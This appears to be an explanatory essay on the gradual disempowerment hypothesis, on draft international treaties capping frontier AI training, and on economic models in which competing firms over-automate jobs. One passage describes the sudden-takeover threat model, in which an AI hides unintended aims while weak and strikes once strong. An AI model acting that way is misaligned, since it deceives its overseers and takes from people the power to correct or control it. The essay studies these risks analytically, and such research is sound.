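# Would international limits on frontier AI stop gradual disempowerment through economic competition?

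## What is gradual disempowerment?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, the state and culture through many separate decisions to use AI, without any AI system seizing power. For example, a company might hand its purchasing to software that gets better prices, and a ministry might have an AI system draft its regulations because the drafts arrive overnight. Each decision may be sensible, but the worry is that enough of them together could leave people with little to decide.

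Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave the hypothesis its name and its fullest statement in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The six researchers posted the paper in January 2025 and published a peer-reviewed version, *Position* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. By October 2026 the idea had reached the general press. CBS News quoted a researcher who calls it "a civilization-scale problem" in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. The hypothesis is far from settled. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours thinks the problem may be very important but is "very uncertain" how likely it is, according to its guide *Gradual disempowerment*. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for what they omit.

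Delegation here means giving an AI system a task or decision that people used to handle, even if a person formally stays in charge. Delegation alone is fairly harmless, since people constantly delegate to accountants and machines and can usually take the job back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, places the danger at the point where people permanently lose the means to revise objectives, rules and authority. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines a smaller problem, in which individuals rely too heavily on a chatbot and come away with a distorted picture of reality or act against their own values. It contrasts this with the more permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues hypothesize.

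### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on six claims. The first is that large systems such as markets and governments broadly produce what people want. They call this alignment, a word AI researchers normally use for whether a single model does what its designers intend; here it covers a whole economy. Alignment in this sense is not automatic, and it does not mean that the economy is just. States have seized property and revoked rights, and ideologies have driven people to genocide. But all of those states and movements needed people to keep them going, so people had some influence over them, and they tended to fall if they could not meet basic needs.

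According to the second claim, explicit control and implicit alignment keep it in place. Explicit control is the deliberate steering people do when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose an employer they approve of. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because those institutions need human work, taxes and cooperation to function.

The paper uses coffee as an example. Someone in a rich country can buy a cup on any morning of the year because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all do their jobs, most of them for their own pay and with no particular concern for the customer. They get paid because the customer has money, which comes mainly from the customer's own work. The customer also has some explicit control and can steer the chain a little by refusing a brand that treats its growers badly, but this explains only a small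 part of why there is coffee. Implicit control explains the rest. Kulveit and colleagues point out that US consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP, and that the share of GDP that pays for labour had stayed near 60% for over a century when they wrote. Because people both supply labour and buy what is produced, the economy mostly makes things for people.

They make a similar argument about governments. A state that needs skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and those people can refuse orders. Culture has a cruder safeguard, because an ideology that ruins the community that holds it tends to disappear along with that community.

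The researchers think implicit alignment matters more than explicit control, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen it absent, which also makes the claim hard to test. Their best evidence is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil revenue or other outside income and so needs its citizens less. Such governments tend to become more independent of their citizens, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. This is only a partial test, because oil revenue replaces taxpayers but not police officers or clerks, and the hypothesis concerns a world in which AI replaces all of them.

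### What changes when AI does the work

The third claim is that if institutions come to need less human labour and thought, explicit control and implicit alignment both weaken. A strike works because the employer cannot run the plant without the strikers, and a boycott works because the boycotters' money matters to the seller. Without wages, most households would lose the money that gives businesses a reason to serve them, unless somebody redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

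Earlier machines did not have this effect, since they either made workers more productive or took over a narrow task. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know which sums were worth doing. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it can increasingly do both the simpler and the more complex work, so a worker who loses the simpler job may find that the more complex one has gone too. In their simplified model, the share of tasks that machines cannot do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse some time before automation is complete. The model is only a sketch, but the path of wages matters for any policy that would freeze the technology partway, because the freeze could come while wages are rising or while they are falling.

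According to the fourth claim, AI will also worsen existing faults in institutions. Institutions already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and capable AI systems may be better than people at earning those rewards. Media companies, for instance, make money from attention, and recommendation algorithms have already helped them make their products more addictive. A stronger system could search for weak points in human psychology much faster than any team of producers.

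Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to disobey. The media company asked for viewing time and got it. 80,000 Hours describes how a whole society could go the same way. A financial firm buys trading systems that beat human traders, and politicians use AI advisers to win elections. These early adopters succeed, and their competitors copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI system, and the share price falls because the system's strategy was better. Officials discover that they don't understand the software behind a public service well enough to change it. Every system has done what it was designed to do, but nobody has specified what the systems should achieve together. People may realize only then that profit, votes and the other measures of success have stopped tracking what is good for them.

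Others had described parts of this before. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano imagined a society that gets better and better at achieving what it can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, at the expense of what it wanted, which was less crime, until human reasoning can no longer steer it. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) imagines a "production web" of fully automated companies that prefer to trade with one another because those deals close faster. Eventually the companies can run without people and have no commercial reason to protect them.

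The more usual story of AI catastrophe is a sudden takeover, in which an AI system acquires aims its makers never intended, hides them while it is weak, and strikes when it is strong enough to win. Researchers who fear this try to keep individual models honest and test them for dangerous abilities. Kulveit and colleagues think this work matters but cannot prevent gradual disempowerment, since the models in their scenario may already do what their owners ask. Their scenario also needs no jump in what AI can do, though it does seem to need steady improvement. The paper's subtitle is *Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development*, and much of the argument depends on AI systems that become "increasingly" capable.

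### How the economy, the state and culture weaken one another

Fifth, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between economy, state and culture can transmit harm as easily as help. This claim is meant to answer the objection that societies have checks and balances, so if the economy stops serving people, voters can elect a government that regulates it. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise lobby against rules on replacement and pay for a culture that welcomes it. The profits from further replacement would then pay for more lobbying. Some of the means already exist, since companies with heavy investments in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) own most of the largest social media sites.

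The researchers also argue that a remedy can do damage of its own, through what they call shifting the burden. Suppose AI takes over most paid work, and the government responds by taxing the profits and paying everyone an income. People can buy things again. But the government used to need its citizens' taxes, so it needed them to be productive and reasonably cooperative, and that helped keep it accountable. Now citizens depend on the government's payments, while it needs very little from them. The economy serves people only as long as the state chooses to make it do so, and the state has fewer reasons of its own to make that choice.

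A state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content also gains power over what they see and say. But giving citizens more direct power over the state leaves it more exposed to any influence AI systems have had on public opinion.

The argument is that redistribution could restore people's income without restoring their bargaining power. This is little reason to oppose redistribution, which people without wages would need anyway. Citizens would still have the vote, so much depends on how long elections would constrain a government that no longer relies on voters for money, soldiers or staff. The paper offers little on this question beyond an analogy with oil states.

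### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The sixth claim is that if these systems together become less aligned with human interests, people could become unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme version of this outcome.

In relative disempowerment, people may live well but have less and less say in any decision. They own shares or receive a public income, the economy grows fast, crime falls and public services work. Elections still take place, but politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and even what the existing law means. More and more economic activity goes toward running AI systems. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America today, which in some ways are livelier than ever, with modern tools and wider audiences, but are marginal within the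 states that surround them.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is nominally rich. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even while entertainment costs almost nothing. Supply chains that people depend on might decline because other customers pay more. The most extreme form of absolute disempowerment is human extinction.

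The researchers count even the comfortable version as a catastrophe if it is permanent, because humanity would have lost the ability to direct its own future. But 80,000 Hours allows that a happy society managed by benevolent AI systems might look like a utopia, and sees the danger in people giving up control unintentionally, in a way that few of them would endorse. The relative version is also harder to notice, because rising incomes would hide it, and by the time incomes fell, people might no longer be able to reverse course. The paper suggests countermeasures, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but concedes that no one has a concrete and plausible plan.

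### Training, inference and the case for a treaty

One candidate for such a plan is an international agreement to limit AI itself. Most proposals of this kind depend on the difference between training a model and running it. Training is the computation that creates or changes an AI model. Developers expose the model to enormous amounts of text, images or other data until it performs its tasks well. Training is often the most computationally demanding part of building a model, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026). Inference is the computation used to run the finished model whenever somebody asks it a question or gives it a task.

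Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a 4 followed by 24 zeros, according to figures in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, at least 25 times as many, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

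Negotiators can write a number like this into a treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses a ceiling on training computation as its model case. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States have drafted a full agreement that would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict research. They mainly fear a takeover by superintelligent AI, but they also expect a halt to help against mass unemployment. They want to preserve access to current AI applications they regard as safe.

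A treaty on training governs what developers can build, so it would not usually forbid a bank from handing its lending decisions to a model already on the market. Gradual disempowerment happens through such choices about how to use AI. The question is whether preventing further advances in AI would stop people from handing over more and more to the systems they already have.

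## What would limits on frontier AI forbid, and what would they leave legal?

No treaty limiting frontier AI is in force, so we have to rely on drafts to see what limits would forbid or allow. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call, a set of promises on testing, accountability and incident reports. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), favours "widespread adoption" of AI and does not mention handing economic or state functions to it. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he warned the Security Council about delegating decisions to AI in war, where he wants people to keep all life-and-death decisions, according to Xinhua's *UN chief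 calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Scher and colleagues published the most detailed draft in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would count chips and inspect data centres. Either of the two governments could veto that body's decisions.

### The limits on training

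| What someone wants to do | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars |
| Train a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Train a new model with less than 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Train an existing model further, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
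| Own a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Declared site and monitoring |
| Run an existing model | Legal |
| Build a specialised application | Legal and encouraged |

An H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few individuals own that many, so the rule on clusters would mainly affect companies, universities and governments.

For a training run in the middle band, a developer would have to hand over all the training code and give the technical body's staff access to all the data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be physically present and approve the run in writing. They would check that the developer used only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

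Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They instead limit the number of operations used in training, which anyone with access to the chips can estimate. Since better methods could make a small training run as productive as a large one, Article VIII of the draft also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading a training run across many small sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips.

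The ceiling was low even for 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted computation, and training gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, took about five times. The draft estimates that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling by the middle of that year. The treaty would forbid training another such model from scratch, but people could keep using the existing ones. The authors concede that preventing this use isn't feasible for many of these models, because their weights (the numbers that make up the finished system) have been published and widely copied. They think inspectors could still prevent large modifications, so the treaty separately caps further training of old models at about a fortieth of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1.

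When the treaty took effect, the strongest systems in use would be those built before it. New models would start at a disadvantage, though better algorithms could still make models of the permitted size more capable.

### What stays legal

Running a finished model, known as inference, would remain legal because the draft defines a training run as any process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", and inference doesn't change them. None of the fifteen articles deals specifically with inference, and the term isn't among the twenty the draft defines. But Article VII, on monitoring chips, treats inference as permitted. It would let the technical body restrict the connections between chips "in order to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training". The commentary gives existing versions of ChatGPT as an example of a legitimate use.

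Article VIII is more explicit about applications. It leaves research on "medical diagnosis, scientific discovery, or industrial automation" unrestricted unless the research advances general abilities toward superintelligence. Industrial automation is one of the clearest forms of delegation, and the article encourages specialised applications of this kind.

The draft treaty deliberately allows continued use of AI. Scher and colleagues present this as a reason for countries to join, since members could keep their AI chips and run their AI services under supervision, while outsiders would generally be unable to buy more chips. A treaty that also restricted which jobs AI may do would offer members much less, but without such restrictions, gradual disempowerment has room to continue.

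A few provisions could still make inference scarcer. Article VI would let the United States and China cap the yearly production of AI chips, while allowing replacement of old chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". Article VII would require owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Either measure might raise the price of running AI enough for some employers to keep their staff, but this would be a side effect. The production cap exists to stop a country from stockpiling chips, leaving the treaty and racing to superintelligence, and the people applying it would not be considering which decisions should stay with people.

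### A bank replaces its loan officers

Suppose a bank downloads gpt-oss-120B before the treaty takes effect and wants it to decide on loans in place of its loan officers.

The bank begins by running the model unmodified. The model has roughly 120 billion parameters and takes up about 240 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The draft's limit for an undeclared cluster works out at 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, so the bank could run several copies on its own premises without telling anyone. If it rents computing power instead, the chips will probably be in a monitored data centre. Inspectors there could ask the operator what the chips are doing and repeat some of the work to check the answer. They would be looking for hidden training runs and would not object to a model, rather than a person, turning down mortgages.

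Next the bank fine-tunes the model, training it a little further on the bank's own past decisions. This does count as training under the draft. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). A million loan files of 2,000 tokens each contain two billion tokens, so the training would take 6 × 120 billion × 2 billion, or about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is a seventh of the level at which monitoring begins, and it is an overestimate, because gpt-oss-120B uses only some of its parameters for any one token. Sixteen H100s could do the training in about a day. The draft's limits apply to each run, so the bank could apparently repeat this every quarter with fresh data.

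For a much larger run, above 10²² FLOP, the bank would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and the technical body's staff would have supervised access to its customers' records. The commentary lists banking data under secrecy laws among the material that staff must not disclose. Most banks would presumably prefer to stay below that threshold.

The bank's programmers then write software around the model that lets it fetch payslips, consult a credit register, apply the bank's lending policy and send the customer an offer. This changes no parameters, which is also why the draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models leaves out techniques such as prompting, and software for lending looks like a specialised application. It is less clear whether a company could sell a general method for getting better work out of old models. Article VIII lists only training methods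 and chips, but its commentary says the ban should also cover advances in the algorithms used for inference. Elsewhere, Scher and colleagues worry that someone could discover a prompting technique that makes an old model perform much better. The technical body would have to draw the line between ordinary programming and restricted research, and many of the improvements that matter for delegation would fall close to it.

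If its business grows, the bank may want more chips. Sales between member countries are presumed acceptable, but the technical body must be notified at least 14 days before each transfer and must agree to it. Once the bank's cluster exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, the chips must be kept in a declared facility. The bank would still own them and could use them remotely, much as companies already use cloud services.

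Finally, the bank dismisses its loan officers. No article of the draft treaty applies. The draft doesn't require that a person review the model's decisions or be able to reverse them, and it doesn't limit how many banks may do the same thing. Domestic banking or employment law might still restrict the bank.

The treaty would still deny the bank the next model. Without a halt, the bank could expect a stronger system within months and plan to give it the difficult cases. With a halt, it would have only a model from 2025 and whatever its programmers could add. If that model handled loans to small businesses with complicated accounts badly, people would keep handling those loans, perhaps for decades. The treaty would therefore restrain delegation wherever existing AI isn't good enough for the work, but hardly at all elsewhere.

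### When would inference need limits too?

Scher and colleagues left inference alone because, as of August 2025, they thought existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. They say a treaty would have to control inference as well as training if somebody had already trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm just by running. They say the same would be true if a model could substantially automate AI development, because it could then find more efficient algorithms and make up for the limits on hardware.

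The difficulty is checking compliance. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) pointed out that a ban on research is relatively easy to verify while people do the research, because inspectors can interview them and track where they work. If AI systems do most of the research, inspectors have to find out whether anyone is using those systems to work on AI development, which is harder because a data centre doing forbidden research may look much the same from outside as one approving mortgages.

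It is unclear whether the models of late 2026 meet either condition, because the draft gives no test and "substantially" is open to argument. A model that writes nearly all of a laboratory's code while people choose the experiments would qualify under a loose reading but perhaps not under a strict one. The Paris Call offers only indirect evidence. Its signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, name cyberattacks and loss of control as risks of frontier models. The developers also promise to be able to shut models down, even when using them internally, but none of this amounts to an admission that any present model could cause a catastrophe.

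Still, a judgement from August 2025 is a poor guide to models more than a year newer. Scher and colleagues also argue that limits should be conservative because nobody can reliably tell in advance when a model will become dangerous. By that reasoning, serious doubt about a model's safety is enough to justify limits, and there is serious doubt about the strongest models of late 2026. Anyone who accepts the case for the treaty should probably now want it to control inference on those models too.

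That would help the loan officers only by accident, because the controls would be aimed at AI research and weapons rather than lending. But governments might confine the strongest models to a few supervised sites or withdraw them altogether, which would leave ordinary businesses with weaker systems and fewer tasks they could safely hand over. Governments could hardly enforce the controls on a model that thousands of companies had already downloaded and could run on a handful of chips. So how much delegation a halt permits would depend a good deal on when it began and which models developers had released by then.

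### Designs that reach further or less far

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes broader restrictions than Scher and colleagues, but its training limit of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times theirs. It would also prohibit models with more than 10¹² parameters or with expected abilities beyond those of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Developers could exceed these limits only if they could guarantee safety. An international agency would approve deployments as well as large training runs, after experts had tested each model for dangerous capabilities. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt.

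The bank could probably still go ahead, since skill at assessing loans isn't a dangerous capability in this sense. Even so, rules about delegation would fit more naturally in an agency that already decides which models may be used than in the other draft's technical body, which counts training operations. The agency would need new criteria, but unlike the technical body, it wouldn't need a new purpose.

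Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, focus more heavily on training. They want a "Compute Pause Button", a system that combines limits built into chips, registers of chip owners, and export controls to make oversized training runs practically impossible. They list "gradual loss of human agency" among the dangers, but argue that existing policy focuses too much on how people use AI and too little on the hardware behind it. That criticism is reasonable if the danger is a model that nobody can contain once it exists. But gradual disempowerment happens through the use of AI, and their remedy moves attention away from use.

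Finke cites Anthony Aguirre for the view that people should never develop certain levels of AI. Aguirre would ban systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. This comes closer to restricting delegation, because autonomy is one of the criteria. A general agent that ran a whole bank without supervision might be banned, but a very capable system that only decided on loans would stay legal because it would lack generality.

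Finke raises another possibility, an international restriction on any AI system that could autonomously do a large fraction of today's cognitive work. Of all these ideas, it most directly addresses the replacement of people, but it would leave narrow systems legal even if they could collectively do that much work. A model for lending, insurance claims or marking exams does a tiny fraction of the world's cognitive work, so each would be within the limit, though ten thousand such models could together do a large fraction. Finke also expects disagreement over which abilities are too valuable to restrict, and doubts that anyone can yet write a definition that would withstand attempts to get around it.

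### How would the limits end?

A halt that ended before anything else had changed would only postpone gradual disempowerment, so the conditions for lifting it matter as much as the ceiling. Scher and colleagues give their agreement no end date and think it might have to last for decades. They suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once researchers had a track record of several years of solving alignment problems, experts agreed that the methods worked, and strong controls on misuse were in place. The world would also need a single, cautious and internationally monitored project to develop AI further. World leaders "may also wish" to require progress on other problems, including unemployment and the concentration of power.

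Those two problems are the closest the draft comes to addressing gradual disempowerment, and they are optional. They would also be hard to solve through the treaty itself. Alignment research could progress while training is paused, which is the purpose of the pause. But unemployment could worsen over the same years as companies found more uses for existing models, and no article would require governments to respond.

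Finke looked at how comparable agreements end, including the treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer, and found none that set conditions for lapsing entirely. They mostly deal with countries that want to leave early. For AI, Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for raising the ceiling. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the limits for two years or let the limits end. The conditions would have to deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and "catastrophic societal developments". The last of these could include a lasting loss of human influence, although Finke's societal examples are rapid job losses and disruption of international relations. One possible condition is that every government report on how it would cope, which a government could do without changing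 anything.

The two proposals also differ on how easily a country could leave. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, and the departing state would have to give up its large clusters of chips or permanently disable them. Finke suggests four months, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build, so that members could respond in time if an outsider began to catch up. The shorter period is easier for a cautious government to accept, but with it, competition from a single country outside the treaty could end the limits within months.

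Finke also considers whether the AI systems already in use are causing harm, but does not rely on this test. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025, and fewer incidents would be weak evidence that it was safe to go on. For gradual disempowerment this evidence would be almost worthless, because the count could fall every year while people delegated more decisions to AI. If the bank's model approves sound loans and rejects bad ones, there is no incident to record, however little the people at the bank still decide.

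Companies would also have a strong interest in the outcome. Finke expects those with money at stake to try to meet whatever condition the treaty sets, regardless of its purpose, and to prepare for the limits to end if they think governments won't renew them. After a five-year halt, many companies would have reorganised their business around the permitted models. They would know which jobs a better model could take over next, and they could be among those pushing governments hardest to allow one.

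## Why do competing firms delegate more than suits them all?

Companies could still use the models they already have after a halt, and how much work they handed over would depend on their incentives. Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons for a firm to delegate to AI. The most familiar is competitive pressure. Once AI systems make better and faster decisions about investments or suppliers, a company that keeps people closely involved in every decision becomes slower and more expensive than its rivals and may eventually go out of business.

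AI is also easier to scale than human staff. A bank needs years to train a good loan officer and can't make copies of her, but it can run another copy of a model for the price of the computing power. The law adds to this advantage, because employers must pay minimum wages and social contributions and meet safety standards for their staff, while few comparable costs apply to AI. Finally, people stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. If a bank expects software to decide on its loans in five years, it has little reason to train a new loan officer today, and a student has little reason to want the job. Fewer people can then do the work, which makes AI more necessary.

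A halt wouldn't change employment law or make finished models harder to copy. It might revive investment in human skills if people expected it to last for decades. A student starting a four-year degree would get much less reassurance from a five-year treaty that governments might not renew.

All this explains why a single firm benefits from delegating. A formal model helps to determine whether firms also benefit as a group.

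### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a market in which firms automate so much that their own profits fall, because workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving in wages, but the worker's lost spending reduces sales at every firm in the market. The paper mentions Block, a payments company that cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Why would firms go ahead if they can all see the loss of customers coming?

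The model has N identical firms. Each decides once, at the same time as the others, what share of its jobs to give to AI. In the basic version, AI does every job exactly as well as a person and costs less. The table gives the model's terms, with numbers for an imaginary market of ten firms that each have 100 jobs paying $100,000.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Saving per automated job (the wage minus the cost of AI) | $60,000 |
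| ℓ | Sales the whole market loses per displaced worker | $40,000 |
| N | Number of firms | 10 |
| k | Integration cost (how steeply the cost of fitting AI into the firm rises as it automates more jobs) | $100,000 |

The lost sales depend on how much income displaced workers fail to recover and how much of that income they would have spent in this market. In the example, they recover a fifth of their pay through new jobs or benefits, and they would have spent half of the $80,000 they don't recover on these firms' products. The integration cost rises with each job because firms automate the easiest jobs first. With k at $100,000, handing over the first job costs about $1,000, the second about $2,000, and so on.

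Suppose a firm has already automated 55 jobs. Automating the 56th would save it $60,000 and cost $56,000 to integrate. The ten firms in the market would together lose $40,000 in sales, but this firm would bear only $4,000 of that loss, so it would just break even and stop there. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the full $40,000. Each would then stop at the 20th job, which costs $20,000 to integrate and just breaks even.

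The general formulas follow from the same reasoning. If a firm automates a share a of its jobs, and the average share across the market is ā, automation changes its profit per job by

s·a − ℓ·ā − (k/2)·a²

Each firm's choice makes up 1/N of the average, so as it raises a, its profit changes at the rate s − ℓ/N − k·a and peaks at a = (s − ℓ/N)/k. When all firms move together, the average rises as fast as a does, so the full ℓ is subtracted and joint profit peaks at (s − ℓ)/k. In the example, s = 0.6, ℓ = 0.4 and k = 1, measured in wages of $100,000. Each firm acting alone automates 0.6 − 0.4/10 = 56% of its jobs, while the joint optimum is 0.6 − 0.4 = 20%.

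These formulas hold when s is between ℓ and k + ℓ/N, which here are 0.4 and 1.04. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also give a direct formula for the gap, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which gives the same 36 percentage points. A tax of $36,000 per automated job would close the gap, because each firm would then pay for the sales that the other nine lose when it automates a job.

### Why foresight and promises don't help

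Every firm in the model knows all this, but none gains by holding back. The figures below show how one firm's profit changes relative to a market where no firm automates.

| | The other nine automate 20 jobs each | The other nine automate 56 jobs each |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 20 jobs | +$200,000 | −$1,096,000 |
| This firm automates 56 jobs | +$848,000 | −$448,000 |

Whatever the others do, the firm earns $648,000 more by automating 56 jobs than by automating 20. Game theorists call a choice like this a dominant strategy. But if all ten firms automate 56 jobs, each ends up $448,000 worse off than if nobody had automated, while if they all automated 20, each would be $200,000 better off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody's dominant strategy leads to a result that everybody likes less than mutual restraint. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use the name only for a version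 without integration costs, where firms automate everything or nothing, but the choice between 20 and 56 jobs has the same structure. Workers lose too, so the money doesn't simply pass from them to the owners.

Suppose five of the ten firms make a pact to maximise their combined profit. They would take half of the lost sales into account and automate 40 jobs each, while the other five would still automate 56 each and benefit from the extra customers. Only a pact of all ten would reduce automation to 20 jobs each, and any member could then gain $648,000 by secretly breaking it. Firms also can't easily see how much a rival has automated, and in a large market no single firm's restraint is worth negotiating over.

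Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes sustain an agreement, because they can later punish any member that breaks it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this would work here, partly because a firm that has dismissed its staff can't easily reverse the decision. That seems the weakest of their reasons, since the threat of a penalty can deter a firm from dismissing staff even if dismissals are hard to reverse. It would still be hard to detect which of hundreds of firms had broken the agreement.

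More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would stop at 20 jobs because it would bear all the lost sales itself. Two firms would stop at 40 each, and the number rises towards 60 as more firms enter. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) traces the general pattern to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people behave when each bears only a small part of the harm they cause.

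Dasdan thinks something similar happened to working hours. US output per hour rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, but annual hours per worker fell by only about a fifth between 1929 and 2000. In his account, firms used the gains to produce more because their competitors did, although shorter hours would have suited firms and workers better. The figures fit his explanation but don't confirm it, because people may also have preferred more money to more free time.

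### What better AI does to the gap

In the model, it matters whether better AI is cheaper or produces more. If AI cost $10,000 less per job, each firm would automate 66 jobs and the joint optimum would rise to 30, so the gap would stay at 36.

Suppose instead that AI produces 10% more than the person it replaces. A firm that automates more than its rivals then has more to sell and takes a larger share of the market. If each firm starts with sales of $150,000 per job, this extra incentive raises automation from 56 jobs to about 66, while the joint optimum stays at 20. No firm gains market share, because they all expand together, and the extra output only lowers prices, because customers have no more to spend than before.

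Lower prices help customers, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare understates this benefit. More productive AI pushes firms further from the point that would maximise their joint profit, but it doesn't necessarily make people poorer overall.

### Does the lost spending really disappear?

The model applies only if firms lose sales in their own market when workers lose their wages. That barely happens in a narrow industry such as banking. Loan officers spend very little of their pay at banks, so a bank that dismisses them loses hardly any business, and the harm falls on shops and restaurants. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the trap mainly among firms that sell everyday goods to a mass market.

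The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the market. If owners spent half of their profits there, the firms in the example would automate only slightly fewer jobs, about 53 each instead of 56.

Interest rates are a bigger problem for the model. Owners save more of their income than workers do, so automation increases saving. In a smoothly working economy, interest rates would then fall until somebody borrowed the money and spent it, so sales would move elsewhere instead of disappearing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this, but they think the loss is real when interest rates are too close to zero to fall much further, or when displaced workers can't borrow. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, agree that automation may depress demand, but argue that central banks could turn the slump into a boom with looser monetary policy, although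 AI would make it harder to balance inflation against employment in the short run. If they are right, the trap is partly a failure of macroeconomic policy that governments already have a tool to address.

In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) challenge the idea that automating is always better for a single firm. They model local services such as law practices and design studios, all of which already use AI. Each firm can keep a full human team, whose salaries it must pay even when business is slow, or let AI do much of the team's work for a fee per job. A full team does better work and earns a wider margin on each sale, so it pays for itself if there are enough customers. Team members also add to customer demand when they spend their wages.

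Two stable outcomes are then possible. If most firms keep their teams, the local market is large enough to support those teams. If most have automated, the market is too small for any firm to gain by rehiring alone, though every firm earned more when all had teams. Banerjee and Wang treat the layoff trap as the special case in which the effect on demand is too weak to change what each firm prefers. Where both outcomes are possible, a temporary payment from automated firms to firms with teams could restore the better one, which would then last without further payments.

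The evidence doesn't yet show which model is right. If the layoff trap is real, profits should fall during mass layoffs, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that workers haven't yet been displaced on a large enough scale, or fast enough, for this to be visible.

### Lost sales and lost influence

A more basic limitation for gradual disempowerment is that the joint optimum of 20 jobs maximises the firms' profits, regardless of how much say people keep. If AI becomes cheap enough and easy enough to integrate that s is at least k + ℓ, the firms' joint optimum is to replace everyone. For instance, if AI cost only $10,000 per job and k fell to $50,000, all ten firms would automate all 100 jobs, even under a perfectly enforced pact. The gap between the competitive outcome and the joint optimum would then be zero, although people would no longer do any of the work.

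Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat what remains at that point as a problem of distribution and suggest a basic income paid for by a tax on profits. Like other redistribution, this wouldn't restore people's bargaining power.

One could try replacing sales with human influence in the model. A firm that keeps people in charge bears the whole cost, while everybody shares the benefit, as if N were very large. But lost influence, unlike lost customers, may never reduce the firms' profits, in which case they would have no reason to protect it even through a pact that included all of them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes closer to this problem. In its model, firms and individuals take the gains from automation and leave the risk of catastrophe to others, while people's capacity for oversight erodes. One danger is that traditional apprenticeships collapse and future supervisors don't get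 the experience they need.

### What would a training cap change?

Neither model includes a treaty, so what follows is an inference from their equations. A training cap would mainly limit what AI can do. It would slow the growth in output per automated job that widens the gap, and it would keep some jobs out of reach. If existing systems could do only 30 of the 100 jobs, each firm in the example would stop at 30, which is 10 above the joint optimum instead of 36 above it. If existing systems could do 60, the cap would make no difference.

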